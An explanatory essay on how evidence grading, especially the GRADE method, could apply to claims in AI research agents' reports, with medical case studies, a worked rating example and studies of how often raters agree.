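# Grading the evidential strength of claims produced by research agents

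## Claims, evidence and what a grade says

Evidence grading means attaching a short label, such as "high" or "low", to a claim to show how well the available evidence supports it. Panels that write clinical guidelines have done this since the late 1970s so that doctors can see which advice is based on large trials and which on opinion. Developers have recently begun to build similar labels into AI systems that write research reports, but it is not clear that grading works in this setting.

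### Research agents and their reports

A research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads sources, sometimes runs analyses, and writes a report of claims. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the design most of them have converged on. The agent breaks an open question into smaller ones, retrieves and reads sources, updates its understanding, and repeats the process until it can write the report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer research agents, and *SurveyWeave* (2026) says a report typically draws on dozens of web pages.

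People already rely on AI answers for serious decisions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures of 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health, and over 200 million consultations on OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. The study tested eight frontier models and agents on questions already answered by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews that collect and appraise all the research on one question. With the Cochrane answers blocked, the best agent scored 0.337, where 1 would mean that the review supported every fact the agent gave and that the agent missed none of the reviewers' conclusions. This score doesn't mean that two thirds of what the agent wrote was false, because a true statement counts against the agent if the review doesn't mention it. The judgements are also uncertain, since two medical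 experts agreed on only 69% of them when deciding whether a review supported a fact. Still, readers of such a report have good reason to want to know which parts they can rely on.

Jung and colleagues had to split each conclusion into single facts before scoring, and anyone grading a report has to do much the same. A claim is one statement that evidence can support or contradict on its own, so "The drug works and is cheap" is two claims.

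Take an invented example. A hospital manager asks an agent whether to buy a home-monitoring service for patients with heart failure. The report comes down to three claims, each with a citation:

1. Home monitoring reduces hospital readmissions among adults with heart failure by 20%. (Citation: a randomized trial in a medical journal.)
2. Orrindale Health, which sells the service, had revenue of $84 million in 2025. (Citation: an article on a trade-news site.)
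3. State law requires a hospital to get a patient's written consent before it sends readings to an outside company. (Citation: a page on a law firm's website.)

Even if every citation is accurate and the manager can find each statement in its source, the manager still knows little about how strong the evidence is. The trial may have enrolled 90 patients at one hospital, while five larger trials found no effect. The trade article may repeat a press release in which "revenue" means signed contracts. The law firm may have written its page before the legislature amended the statute. All three claims look the same in the report because each has only a citation number after it.

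The usual checks on an agent's report do not close this gap. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a good report should base its claims on the evidence the agent collected, be consistent across those sources, and complete the task. The first two criteria compare the report with the pages the agent collected, so an agent that collected poor pages and summarised them faithfully could pass both.

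Readers seem to treat the citation itself as a sign of support. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, some with one and some with five, and for part of the group the links came at random from other people's questions. Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without, even when the links were random and so added no evidence, though valid links raised trust more. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants checked the links on 193 of the 1,976 answers with at least one citation, just under 10%. These were short answers to whatever people felt like asking in March 2024, with nothing at stake, and a hospital manager would presumably check more often.

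### Truth, evidence, confidence and recommendation

If an agent marked the first claim "strong", the manager could take that to mean at least four things: the claim is true, the evidence for it is strong, the agent is confident in it, or the hospital should go ahead and buy. The four often go together, which is why people confuse them, but they diverged in the case of blood sugar control in intensive care.

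Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. In 2001 a trial of 1,548 patients in one hospital's surgical intensive care unit tested insulin treatment that held blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dl, and fewer of the treated patients died. A second trial, of 1,200 patients in the same hospital's medical unit, found fewer complications but no fewer deaths. Many professional organisations recommended this tight control mainly because of these two trials, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, and hospitals adopted it quickly. The American Diabetes Association's *Standards of Medical Care in Diabetes* (2008) advised keeping critically ill patients as close to 110 mg/dl as possible and gave the advice an A, its top grade. The association reserved A for clear or supportive evidence from well-conducted, adequately powered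 randomized trials, which could include a good trial at a single institution.

Two studies undermined this support within about a year. *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (August 2008) pooled 29 trials with 8,432 patients and found no significant difference in hospital deaths, with 21.6% dying under tight control and 23.3% under usual care. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009), a trial of 6,104 patients, found that 27.5% of the tightly controlled patients had died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the others. Severe low blood sugar, which is itself dangerous, occurred in 6.8% of the first group and 0.5% of the second.

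So the claim that tight control saves lives in intensive care had the best grade available and was false, at least as a general claim. (The opposite claim, that it kills, now looks shaky too. Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults*, pooled the individual records of 14,171 patients and got a risk ratio for death of 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.07. The extra episodes of severe low blood sugar are beyond doubt.)

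The grade may have been too high. The second trial had not found a drop in deaths, and the association itself noted that 18.7% of patients in that trial had suffered severe low blood sugar and that investigators had stopped two further trials early. A stricter system would probably have given a lower grade, but it would still give high grades to some false claims, though fewer. A grade describes the evidence in hand, and unless that evidence amounts to proof, some well-graded claims will turn out false. A grading system would be discredited if its well-graded claims failed more often than their grades imply, and one case cannot show that.

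A medical reversal occurs when a randomized trial finds an established practice no better than what came before it, or than doing less. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 reports of randomized trials and counted 396 reversals, or 13%. Many of these practices may never have had strong support, so without more work the figure can't be used as the error rate of well-supported medicine. For example, the reversals include vitamin A for newborns, and the World Health Organization had already called the evidence for it insufficient. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) uses the reversals as examples of false claims with strong evidence and labels the evidence for nearly all of them "high", which looks too generous for the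 same reason.

A claim can also deserve a low grade and turn out to be true, as happened with stomach ulcers. In 1982 most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and lifestyle. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren studied biopsies from 100 patients, found a then unknown bacterium in almost everyone who had an ulcer or an inflamed stomach, and proposed that it played a part in causing the disease. On the diabetes association's scale, a series of cases like this would have earned a C. They were right, and when the Nobel Assembly (2005) awarded them the prize, it attributed more than 90% of duodenal ulcers to the bacterium. But a grader would have been correct to mark the claim "low" in 1982, because the treatment studies and experiments on volunteers that established the cause came later.

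The strength of evidence also depends on the claim's wording. The 100 biopsies were decent evidence that the bacterium is common in people with ulcers, but poor evidence that it causes them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) uses the term "claim drift" for the shift from a claim the evidence supports to a stronger one it doesn't, and argues that a calibrated output should state both claims. In the manager's report, "reduced readmissions in one trial" and "reduces readmissions" would deserve different grades on the same evidence.

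Confidence, whether a person's state of mind or a number a model produces, can differ from the strength of the evidence. Marshall and Warren were very confident on thin evidence, while colleagues who looked at the same biopsies had little confidence. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, random links changed confidence without changing the evidence. Earlier research reviewed by Tayebi Arasteh also finds that the certainty language models state often fails to match whether they are right. An agent's claim labelled "90% confident" therefore still needs an account of the evidence.

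A recommendation also depends on costs, harms and what people want. In the list that gave tight control an A, the diabetes association also tells hospitals to order blood sugar monitoring for every patient with diabetes. It grades this advice E, for expert consensus or clinical experience. E is the weakest category of evidence, but firm advice is sensible here because monitoring is cheap and nobody is likely to run a trial that leaves patients unmonitored. Similarly, even if the law firm's page is poor evidence for the consent rule, the manager has good reason to ask for a signature, because doing so costs little compared with what breaking the law could cost. With the treatment claim, the opposite may happen, and the hospital may decline an effective service because it cannot afford it.

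Problems arise when institutions confuse the two. *Quantity Over Quality* (Esposito, Selker and Salem, 2015) describes how strict glucose control became a quality measure, a standard used to judge and sometimes pay hospitals. The measure rested on the single trial in surgical patients and also spread to non-surgical units. In 2011 the American College of Physicians advised against the practice.

### Grading a source, a body of evidence or a claim

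A grader also has to decide whether a grade applies to a source, a body of evidence or a claim. For the treatment claim, the source is the cited trial, and the claim is the statement about 20% fewer readmissions. The body of evidence is everything found that bears on that claim, which here means all the trials of home monitoring for heart failure. A well-run trial can have a result that most of the other evidence contradicts, and the same trial can be good evidence about readmissions but nearly useless as evidence about deaths. For the revenue claim, twenty news articles that copy one press release are twenty sources but hardly more evidence than one article.

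Existing AI tools do not always keep these apart. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for brain-imaging research in psychiatry, prompts a language model to read one study and fill in a form in the style of GRADE, the grading method most common in clinical guidelines. The form's fields include inconsistency, publication bias and strength of recommendation. Inconsistency is disagreement between studies, and publication bias is the absence of studies that nobody published, so neither is a property of a single paper. The model still has to rate inconsistency as "low", "moderate" or "high".

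Policy Atlas' *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes a more careful method. The tool scores each document by type, with systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion at the bottom, and then scores each theme, a cluster of similar policies. A theme takes the highest qualifying score among its documents, subject to caps for problems such as small samples or reliance on a single study. The developers list no cap for disagreement between studies, which was the warning sign in the glucose case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attaches its labels to individual pieces of evidence and to narrowly worded claims, never to the venue that published them. It adds that a broad recommendation does not become strong just because several suggestive sources agree. Its author was the only person who graded the evidence and reports no check by a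 second reader.

### Why medicine built grading systems

Medicine went through these confusions earlier. In 1979, a Canadian national task force on routine health check-ups issued one of the earliest explicit schemes for grading evidence. Randomized trials were level I evidence, studies that observe patients without assigning treatment were level II, and expert opinion was level III. The level also determined the strength of the recommendation, so good evidence led to strong advice.

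Anyone could apply this scheme, but it hid hard judgements, such as whether a small, badly designed trial, or several trials that contradict one another, should count as level I. Atkins, Eccles and colleagues raised these objections in 2004 in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, written on behalf of the GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) Working Group. By then many organisations had written their own schemes. The group picked six prominent ones and had twelve assessors judge each against twelve criteria, such as clarity and whether the categories were sufficient. The assessors agreed poorly with one another. They considered only one system suitable for all four kinds of question (whether a treatment works, whether it harms, how to diagnose, what to expect), and none usable by professionals, patients and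 policy makers alike.

The paper's summary also reports low reproducibility for all six systems, meaning that two people grading the same evidence might well reach different grades. This was the assessors' opinion, and nobody gave the same evidence to two graders and compared the results. The assessors answered "probably not", "not sure" or "probably" when asked whether each system's assessments were reproducible, and Atkins and colleagues write in the discussion that they largely agreed they were not sure. Most of the assessors had also helped to develop one of the systems under review.

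Two of the conclusions bear on research agents. Atkins and colleagues wanted the quality of the evidence judged separately from the balance between benefits and harms, two judgements that had been linked in 1979. They also wanted systematic reviews kept out of the hierarchy of evidence, because an excellent review may find only poor studies, or none. Policy Atlas goes against this advice by putting reviews at the top of its scale. An agent that scores documents by type will tend to make the same mistake, since it is much easier to detect the word "review" in a title than to assess the quality of the studies reviewed.

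What should an honest label on a research agent's claim contain? Policy Atlas' developers first tried a rating out of five stars from a language model, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell how the tool had arrived at them. The manager with three claims about home monitoring would want to know at least how far to trust each source, how much of the relevant evidence the agent found, and whether that evidence is still current. Two separate questions are whether people or machines can assign such labels consistently, and whether claims with better labels hold up more often.

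## How GRADE rates a body of evidence

GRADE sorts a body of evidence into one of four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low or very low. The rater frames a question, decides what the rating will be about, sets a starting level based on the type of study, and then lowers or raises it for a short list of reasons. Methodologists and guideline developers began work on the method in 2000. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023) lists Cochrane and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence among the organisations that endorse it.

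The current statement of the method is Core GRADE, a series of seven articles published in the medical journal BMJ in 2025 by Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's leading developers, and his colleagues. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt (2025) explains that after 20 years of separate papers, the guidance had become out of date and poorly organised. Core GRADE is narrower than GRADE as a whole, covering only comparisons between two treatments (or a treatment and no treatment) from the patient's perspective.

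### The question and the target

The rater first turns the claim into a question that specifies a population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) treats this question as the foundation for everything that follows. The hospital manager's first claim was that home monitoring reduces readmissions among adults with heart failure by 20%. It has a population, an intervention and an outcome, but no comparison or time period. A gradable version would compare home monitoring plus usual care with usual care alone, in adults with heart failure who have just left hospital, and count readmissions within six months. The rater rates each outcome separately, so the evidence on readmissions may be moderate while the evidence on deaths is low.

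A Core GRADE rating expresses how sure one can be that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. It does not apply to a single figure such as "20%". *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a choice of two thresholds, the null, which means no difference, and the minimal important difference (MID), which is the smallest change in an outcome that patients perceive as important.

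The pooled estimate of the effect then determines the target. If it is larger than the MID, the rater grades the certainty that the treatment has an important effect, and if it is smaller, the certainty that the treatment has little or no effect. When the threshold is the null, the rater normally grades the certainty that any benefit (or harm) exists.

The MID has to be an absolute difference. A treatment that halves a risk might lower it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, and patients could reasonably ignore the first reduction but want the second.

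### The starting level

GRADE initially rates evidence from randomized trials as high and evidence from non-randomized studies as low. Non-randomized studies start lower because people who get a treatment in ordinary practice often differ from those who don't, for instance in how ill they are. Statistical adjustment removes only some of this difference, and what remains is called residual confounding.

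As an exception, a study without a control group can provide high-certainty evidence about harms that almost never occur without the treatment. One study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. Almost nobody has a perforated bowel in a given month without the procedure, so a control group would have added little.

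Setting the starting level is harder to automate than it looks because study labels are unreliable. Kolaski and colleagues point out that even trained methodologists often disagree when classifying study designs, and that many papers describe their own design wrongly or not at all.

### Five reasons for rating down

Bias is a systematic deviation from the true effect, as opposed to random error. A study is at risk of bias when it lacks safeguards such as blinding (keeping patients, staff or assessors unaware of who received which treatment). Under *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the rater classifies every study as low or high risk and then checks how much weight each group carries in the pooled result. If high-risk studies dominate (the suggested cut-offs are 55% or 65% of the weight), the rater usually lowers the rating by one level. In a review of 15 trials on getting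 young children to eat more vegetables, high-risk trials carried 69% of the weight, so the reviewers lowered the rating.

If studies at low risk of bias carry a fair share of the weight, the rater compares their results with those of the high-risk studies. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, while the high-risk trials found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not rate down. If the two groups' results had been similar, the reviewers would have used all the trials, again without rating down, because the flaws apparently had not biased the results.

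The direction of the bias also matters. In unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine, clinicians knew who was taking the extra drug and would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. That should have inflated the count of side effects, yet the trials found no important increase. The lack of blinding therefore strengthened the conclusion, and the reviewers did not change the rating.

Disagreement between studies counts as inconsistency only if it is unexplained. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) tells raters to look at a plot of the results and check how far apart the estimates are, which side of the threshold they fall on, and how much their confidence intervals overlap (a 95% confidence interval is the range in which the true effect plausibly lies). In its example, 13 studies of a local painkiller after knee replacement gave a pooled reduction in pain of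 14 mm on a 100 mm scale. All but one study favoured the painkiller, so a rater whose threshold is no effect has no reason to lower the rating. If the threshold is instead a minimal important difference (MID) of 10 mm, five studies fall short of it and eight reach it, so the rater should lower the rating. If a difference between patients or treatments credibly explains the variation, and the reviewers predicted it in advance, they rate each subgroup separately instead.

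Evidence is indirect when the studies answer a somewhat different question from the one asked. The difference can be in the population, intervention, comparator or outcome (PICO). Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, worry most about surrogate outcomes, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. For example, trials comparing two procedures for a narrowed heart valve measured the valve's area at 30 months, but patients want to know whether they will be short of breath years later. Populations can also change after a trial. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19, but the omicron variant then replaced the virus that the trial patients had caught, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies bound poorly to it. The trials became very indirect evidence for patients with omicron, although the quality of the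 trials had not changed.

Whether evidence is direct can depend on who is using it. In a trial with more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden, some were invited to have a colonoscopy. The invitation prevented about 2 bowel cancers per 1,000 people over ten years, although many of those invited never came. This result is direct evidence for a health ministry planning a programme of invitations. It is less direct for someone deciding whether to have a colonoscopy, who needs to know the effect of having one. A further analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that effect at about 6 cancers prevented per 1,000 people, but with a higher risk of bias.

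In Core GRADE, the rater lowers the rating for imprecision if the 95% confidence interval crosses the chosen threshold. For example, corticosteroids for pneumonia led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The interval excludes zero, so a rater whose threshold is no effect does not lower the rating. The same is true if the threshold is a minimal important difference (MID) of 5 deaths per 1,000, but an MID of 10 falls inside the interval, so the rater lowers the rating.

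A very wide interval can lower the rating by two levels. A lower dose of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues would rate the evidence down by two levels.

Raters do an extra check on surprisingly large effects, because these often shrink when someone repeats the study. If a treatment appears to cut a risk by more than 30% or 40%, the rater checks whether the studies together include as many patients as one properly planned trial would need, a number called the optimal information size. If they don't, the rater lowers the rating even when the interval does not cross the threshold.

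Publication bias distorts the pooled result because the missing studies are mostly unfavourable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held records of 74 trials of antidepressants. It judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or doubtful, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. The journals therefore contained 48 apparently positive trials and 3 others.

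Raters seldom have such records. They can check whether small studies with poor results seem to be missing, but this check is unreliable with fewer than ten studies, and other causes can produce the same pattern. A set of small industry-funded trials is also a warning sign, as with 11 company-sponsored trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, none with more than 234 participants. Core GRADE allows only two ratings for publication bias, "undetected" and "strongly suspected", and "undetected" doesn't imply that nothing is missing.

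### Reasons for rating up

Non-randomized studies start with a low rating, but the rater may raise it by one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, or by two levels if the risk changes fivefold. Confounding alone is unlikely to produce effects that large. Babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death compared with babies who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating by one level.

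The second reason is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment goes with more of the effect. Such a gradient can be misleading. For example, several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

*GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) includes confounding that works against the observed effect as a third reason, which Core GRADE drops. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still survive more often than the rest. Any remaining difference in how sick the groups were would make the drug look less effective, so its true benefit is probably larger than it looks.

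### A worked rating

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that an agent finds six randomized trials of home monitoring for heart failure, with 3,250 patients in all. Under usual care, 300 of every 1,000 patients return to hospital within six months. The pooled relative risk with monitoring is 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 0.95. This corresponds to 45 fewer readmissions per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 15 to 72 fewer.

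The manager asks some patients and settles on an MID of 30 per 1,000. Since 45 is more than 30, the target is an important reduction in readmissions. The trials are randomized, so the rating starts at high.

1. Risk of bias: patients know whether they have a monitor at home, and so do the doctors who decide on readmission. A doctor may be readier to send a monitored patient home, which would exaggerate the benefit. All six trials have this problem. Down one level, to moderate.
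2. Inconsistency: the six relative risks range from 0.78 to 0.93 and their intervals overlap widely. No change.
3. Indirectness: the patients and devices resemble the hospital's own. No change.
4. Imprecision: the interval from 72 to 15 crosses 30. Down one level, to low. It comes nowhere near harm, so one level is enough.
5. Publication bias: public funders paid for most of the trials, and the trial registries list no missing ones. Undetected, so no change.

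The result is low certainty because of unblinded trials and an imprecise estimate. In GRADE's standard wording, a treatment "has" a benefit at high certainty, "likely has" one at moderate and "may have" one at low. At very low certainty, the rater writes only that the effect is very uncertain. Here the rater would write "Home monitoring may have an important benefit". Reviewers present such results in a summary of findings table (Guyatt, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 6*), which gives the relative and absolute effect for each outcome next to its rating.

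The same six trials produce different grades under different thresholds:

| Threshold | Target of the rating | Reasons for rating down | Certainty | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Any reduction | Risk of bias | Moderate | Likely reduces readmissions |
| MID of 10 per 1,000 | Important reduction | Risk of bias | Moderate | Likely has an important benefit |
| MID of 30 per 1,000 | Important reduction | Risk of bias, imprecision | Low | May have an important benefit |
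| MID of 50 per 1,000 | Little or no benefit | Imprecision | Moderate | Likely has little to no benefit |

The last row follows from the rules, though it may look like a mistake. The estimate of 45 is below the MID of 50, so the target switches to little or no benefit. If bias exaggerated the benefit, the true effect is even smaller. That supports the conclusion, as in the primaquine trials, so the rater has no reason to rate down for the bias.

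So two nearly opposite conclusions from the same data can both be rated "moderate", and neither is wrong, because they answer different questions. An agent that printed "moderate certainty" beside the claim without stating what the rating refers to and the threshold used would tell the manager very little. None of the four ratings is about the original figure of 20%, or 60 fewer readmissions per 1,000, which lies inside the interval but isn't the best estimate.

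### Why the recommendation is a separate step

A guideline panel uses these ratings to help decide what to advise. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) distinguishes strong recommendations, for cases where the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, from conditional ones, where the balance is closer. Besides certainty, the panel considers harms, costs and what patients value, though costs matter mainly when it advises on whole populations.

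Schünemann and colleagues illustrate the gap between certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation with an inoperable form of lung cancer. High-certainty evidence shows that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthens life by a few months on average. But chemotherapy is hard on patients, and they differ in whether they would accept it for that gain, so a panel may make only a weak recommendation. More trials would not help much, since the disagreement is about what the extra months are worth. If a single grade covered both certainty and strength, a doctor who saw "weak" would not know whether to wait for better evidence or to discuss the trade-off with the patient.

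Strong recommendations can also rest on weak evidence, as with blood sugar monitoring in hospitals, but Core GRADE normally reserves them for evidence of high or moderate certainty and allows exceptions only in special circumstances. For example, after omicron arrived, the World Health Organization's panel had only very indirect evidence about the covid-19 antibodies in patients with the new variant, but it still strongly recommended against the antibodies because they were very unlikely to work.

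The separation isn't complete, however, because the MID is itself a judgement about what matters to patients and, as the table shows, it can change the certainty rating. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues accept this and suggest that reviewers who want to leave value judgements to others may use the null. The null is probably the better default for an agent that knows nothing about its reader, although the agent then rates only whether a benefit exists, not whether it is big enough to matter.

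### Judgements the rules leave open

Although these steps are explicit, a program could not run them from the rules alone, because several need inputs that the rules do not supply. For example, the rules do not set how many flaws put a study at high risk of bias. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe a review of stomach-protecting drugs in intensive care that counted a trial as high risk if it failed on one item, a review of red meat and heart disease that required two items out of seven, and a review of antipsychotics and bone fractures that required three out of eight. They think one or two is reasonable and more is questionable. Settling the matter would require knowing how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and they write, "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

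People can disagree about even a single item. In the home-monitoring trials, the lack of blinding counted against the evidence because doctors might send monitored patients home more readily. But one could argue that reassuring doctors is part of how monitoring works, which would make this a real effect of the service rather than a bias. The rating would then go back up a level.

The optimal information size also depends on the rater's judgment. To calculate it, the rater assumes a modest reduction in risk, "typically 20% or 25%". If 10% of untreated patients have the bad outcome, the usual formula gives about 4,000 patients for a 25% reduction and about 6,400 for a 20% reduction. A set of trials with 5,000 patients would therefore be large enough if the rater assumes 25% but too small if the rater assumes 20%. Raters often make the mistake of skipping the calculation, which makes the evidence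 from small studies with dramatic results seem stronger than it is.

Guyatt doesn't seem to regard this openness as a defect. On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* web page, he answers a user's question about two large trials with a relative risk of death of 0.88 and an interval from 0.75 to 1.13. Because the interval crosses the null, he would rate down for imprecision at least once, and he would be inclined to do so twice if there were no other problems. If the evidence had already lost a level for another reason, he might rate down only once for imprecision, so that the final rating was low rather than very low. He says that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts of the people making the ratings", and that if a rating feels wrong, the rater has misapplied GRADE.

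This may be sensible for an experienced panel, but it means that the reasons printed beside a grade are partly chosen to fit the grade. It also leaves a research agent or a novice with no fixed procedure in hard cases, and it lets two competent raters reach different grades from the same trials.

Many raters make the opposite mistake and look for a single number on which to base the rating. For inconsistency, that number is I-squared, the percentage of the variation between study results that is due to real differences rather than chance. It doesn't measure how far apart the results are, though people often read it that way. If two trials find relative risks of 0.80 and 0.90, with a 30% risk under usual care and 500 patients in each arm, chance easily explains the gap and I-squared is 0%. With 6,000 patients in each arm, the same two results give an I-squared of about 87%, because larger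 trials measure the effects more precisely. In the knee-replacement studies, I-squared was 94.5%, although 12 of the 13 results pointed the same way. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues say only that serious inconsistency is rare when I-squared is below 30%.

Another shortcut is to count domains. *Pulmonary Telerehabilitation in COPD Patients* (2025), a systematic review of remote exercise programmes for people with lung disease, defines high certainty as all five domains satisfied, moderate as four, low as three and very low as two. This method is easy to apply and program, but it treats every concern as either present or absent, so it cannot lower the rating by two levels for a single very serious problem. It also ignores the lower starting rating for non-randomized studies.

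Concern within a domain is a matter of degree. On the Clarity Research page, Guyatt lets a rater take off one level for two concerns together, such as some risk of bias and some suspicion of unpublished trials, when neither would justify it alone. A rater can also record that a rating sits near the top or bottom of its level. In the home-monitoring example, the interval ended at 15 fewer readmissions per 1,000. The certainty would have been moderate with an MID of 14 and low with an MID of 16, though few patients could tell those two thresholds apart.

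## Whether two raters give the same grade

If one rater grades the evidence "low" and a second would have graded it "moderate", the grade depends as much on the rater as on the evidence. Researchers have measured how often raters disagree by having several people grade the same evidence and comparing their grades.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but it is misleading when one grade is much more common than the others. Suppose two raters grade 100 bodies of evidence as "low" or "moderate". Each grades 80 of them "low", and they agree on 80 of the 100. If both had assigned grades at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 68% of items on average (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% on "low" and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% on "moderate").

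Kappa, the usual statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater had called half the items "low" and they had still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Researchers conventionally call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

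Kappa is useless when one rater gives every item the same answer. Suppose the first rater calls all of the evidence direct and the second calls 41% of it direct. They agree on 41% of items, but chance agreement is also 41%, so kappa is 0. Kappa would be 0 for any other percentage below 100%, however close the second rater came to the first. If both raters call everything direct, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, and the formula gives 0 divided by 0. In both cases, researchers usually say that they could not calculate kappa, and report the percentage agreement instead.

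Several studies use other statistics. Weighted kappa counts near misses, such as "low" against "very low", as partial agreement. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. For the two raters above, its estimate is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, which gives a score of 0.71 instead of 0.375. AC1 tends to be higher than kappa when one grade dominates. The intraclass correlation compares the variation between items with the variation between raters. Figures from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

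### Trained raters and ordinary users

The most favourable evidence comes from GRADE's own developers and their colleagues. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, recruited 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group. After two training exercises, each person graded the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then using GRADE. Reliability on first impressions was 0.31 among the students and 0.27 among the members, so knowing GRADE well did not improve agreement at that stage. With GRADE, reliability rose to 0.66 among the students and 0.72 among the members. Everyone used GRADE second, so part of the gain, though probably not most of it, may come from looking at the evidence twice.

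The raters then formed random pairs and submitted consensus ratings, which were no more reliable. Reliability rose when Mustafa and colleagues counted three raters (0.80 and 0.74) or four (0.84 and 0.79). Adding raters makes their average steadier without making any two of them agree better, which suggests that the figures describe averages. If one person's rating has reliability r, the standard formula for an average of k ratings is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The published figures fit this formula closely if we assume that the two groups' results for three and four raters have been switched. On that reading, 0.66 and 0.72 describe the average of two raters, and the reliability of one person's grade is only about 0.49 among the students and 0.56 among the members. The reliability of first impressions also drops, to 0.18 and 0.16, so GRADE still helps a great deal.

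Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, studied raters closer to the typical user. Four reviewers, with between 4 and more than 10 years' experience of systematic reviews but no formal training in GRADE, graded the evidence in three reviews from their own centre, with two of them rating each review independently. In the table, decimals are kappas, and percentages are simple agreement, used where at least one rater gave the same rating every time.

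| | Bronchiolitis in infants (51 ratings) | Torn shoulder tendons (24 ratings) | Pain after hip fracture (36 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Raters agreed poorly on precision in all three reviews. They also disagreed on the overall grade, partly because some thought that any evidence, even one study, deserved at least "low", and kept "very low" for cases with no evidence.

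Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach*, ran a larger test for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which uses its own adaptation of GRADE. They gave 22 experienced reviewers ten exercises on drugs for depression and rheumatoid arthritis. Agreement on the overall grade was 0.20 by AC1, which is close to chance. Two of Hartling's raters also took part, so the studies aren't fully independent. In an early pilot by the GRADE Working Group, which Berkman and colleagues describe, 17 raters graded 12 outcomes with little more agreement (a kappa of 0.27), and for four outcomes they agreed slightly less than chance would predict.

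### Why the figures differ

Training explains some of the gap, but general experience doesn't seem to. In the AHRQ test, reviewers with more experience of systematic reviews agreed more often about the separate domains but less often about the overall grade. This finding is weak because everyone in the test was fairly experienced and the subgroups were small. Still, it fits with Mustafa and colleagues' finding that students did nearly as well as GRADE's own members after two exercises. A short course in one procedure may improve agreement more than years of practice at centres that each have their own methods.

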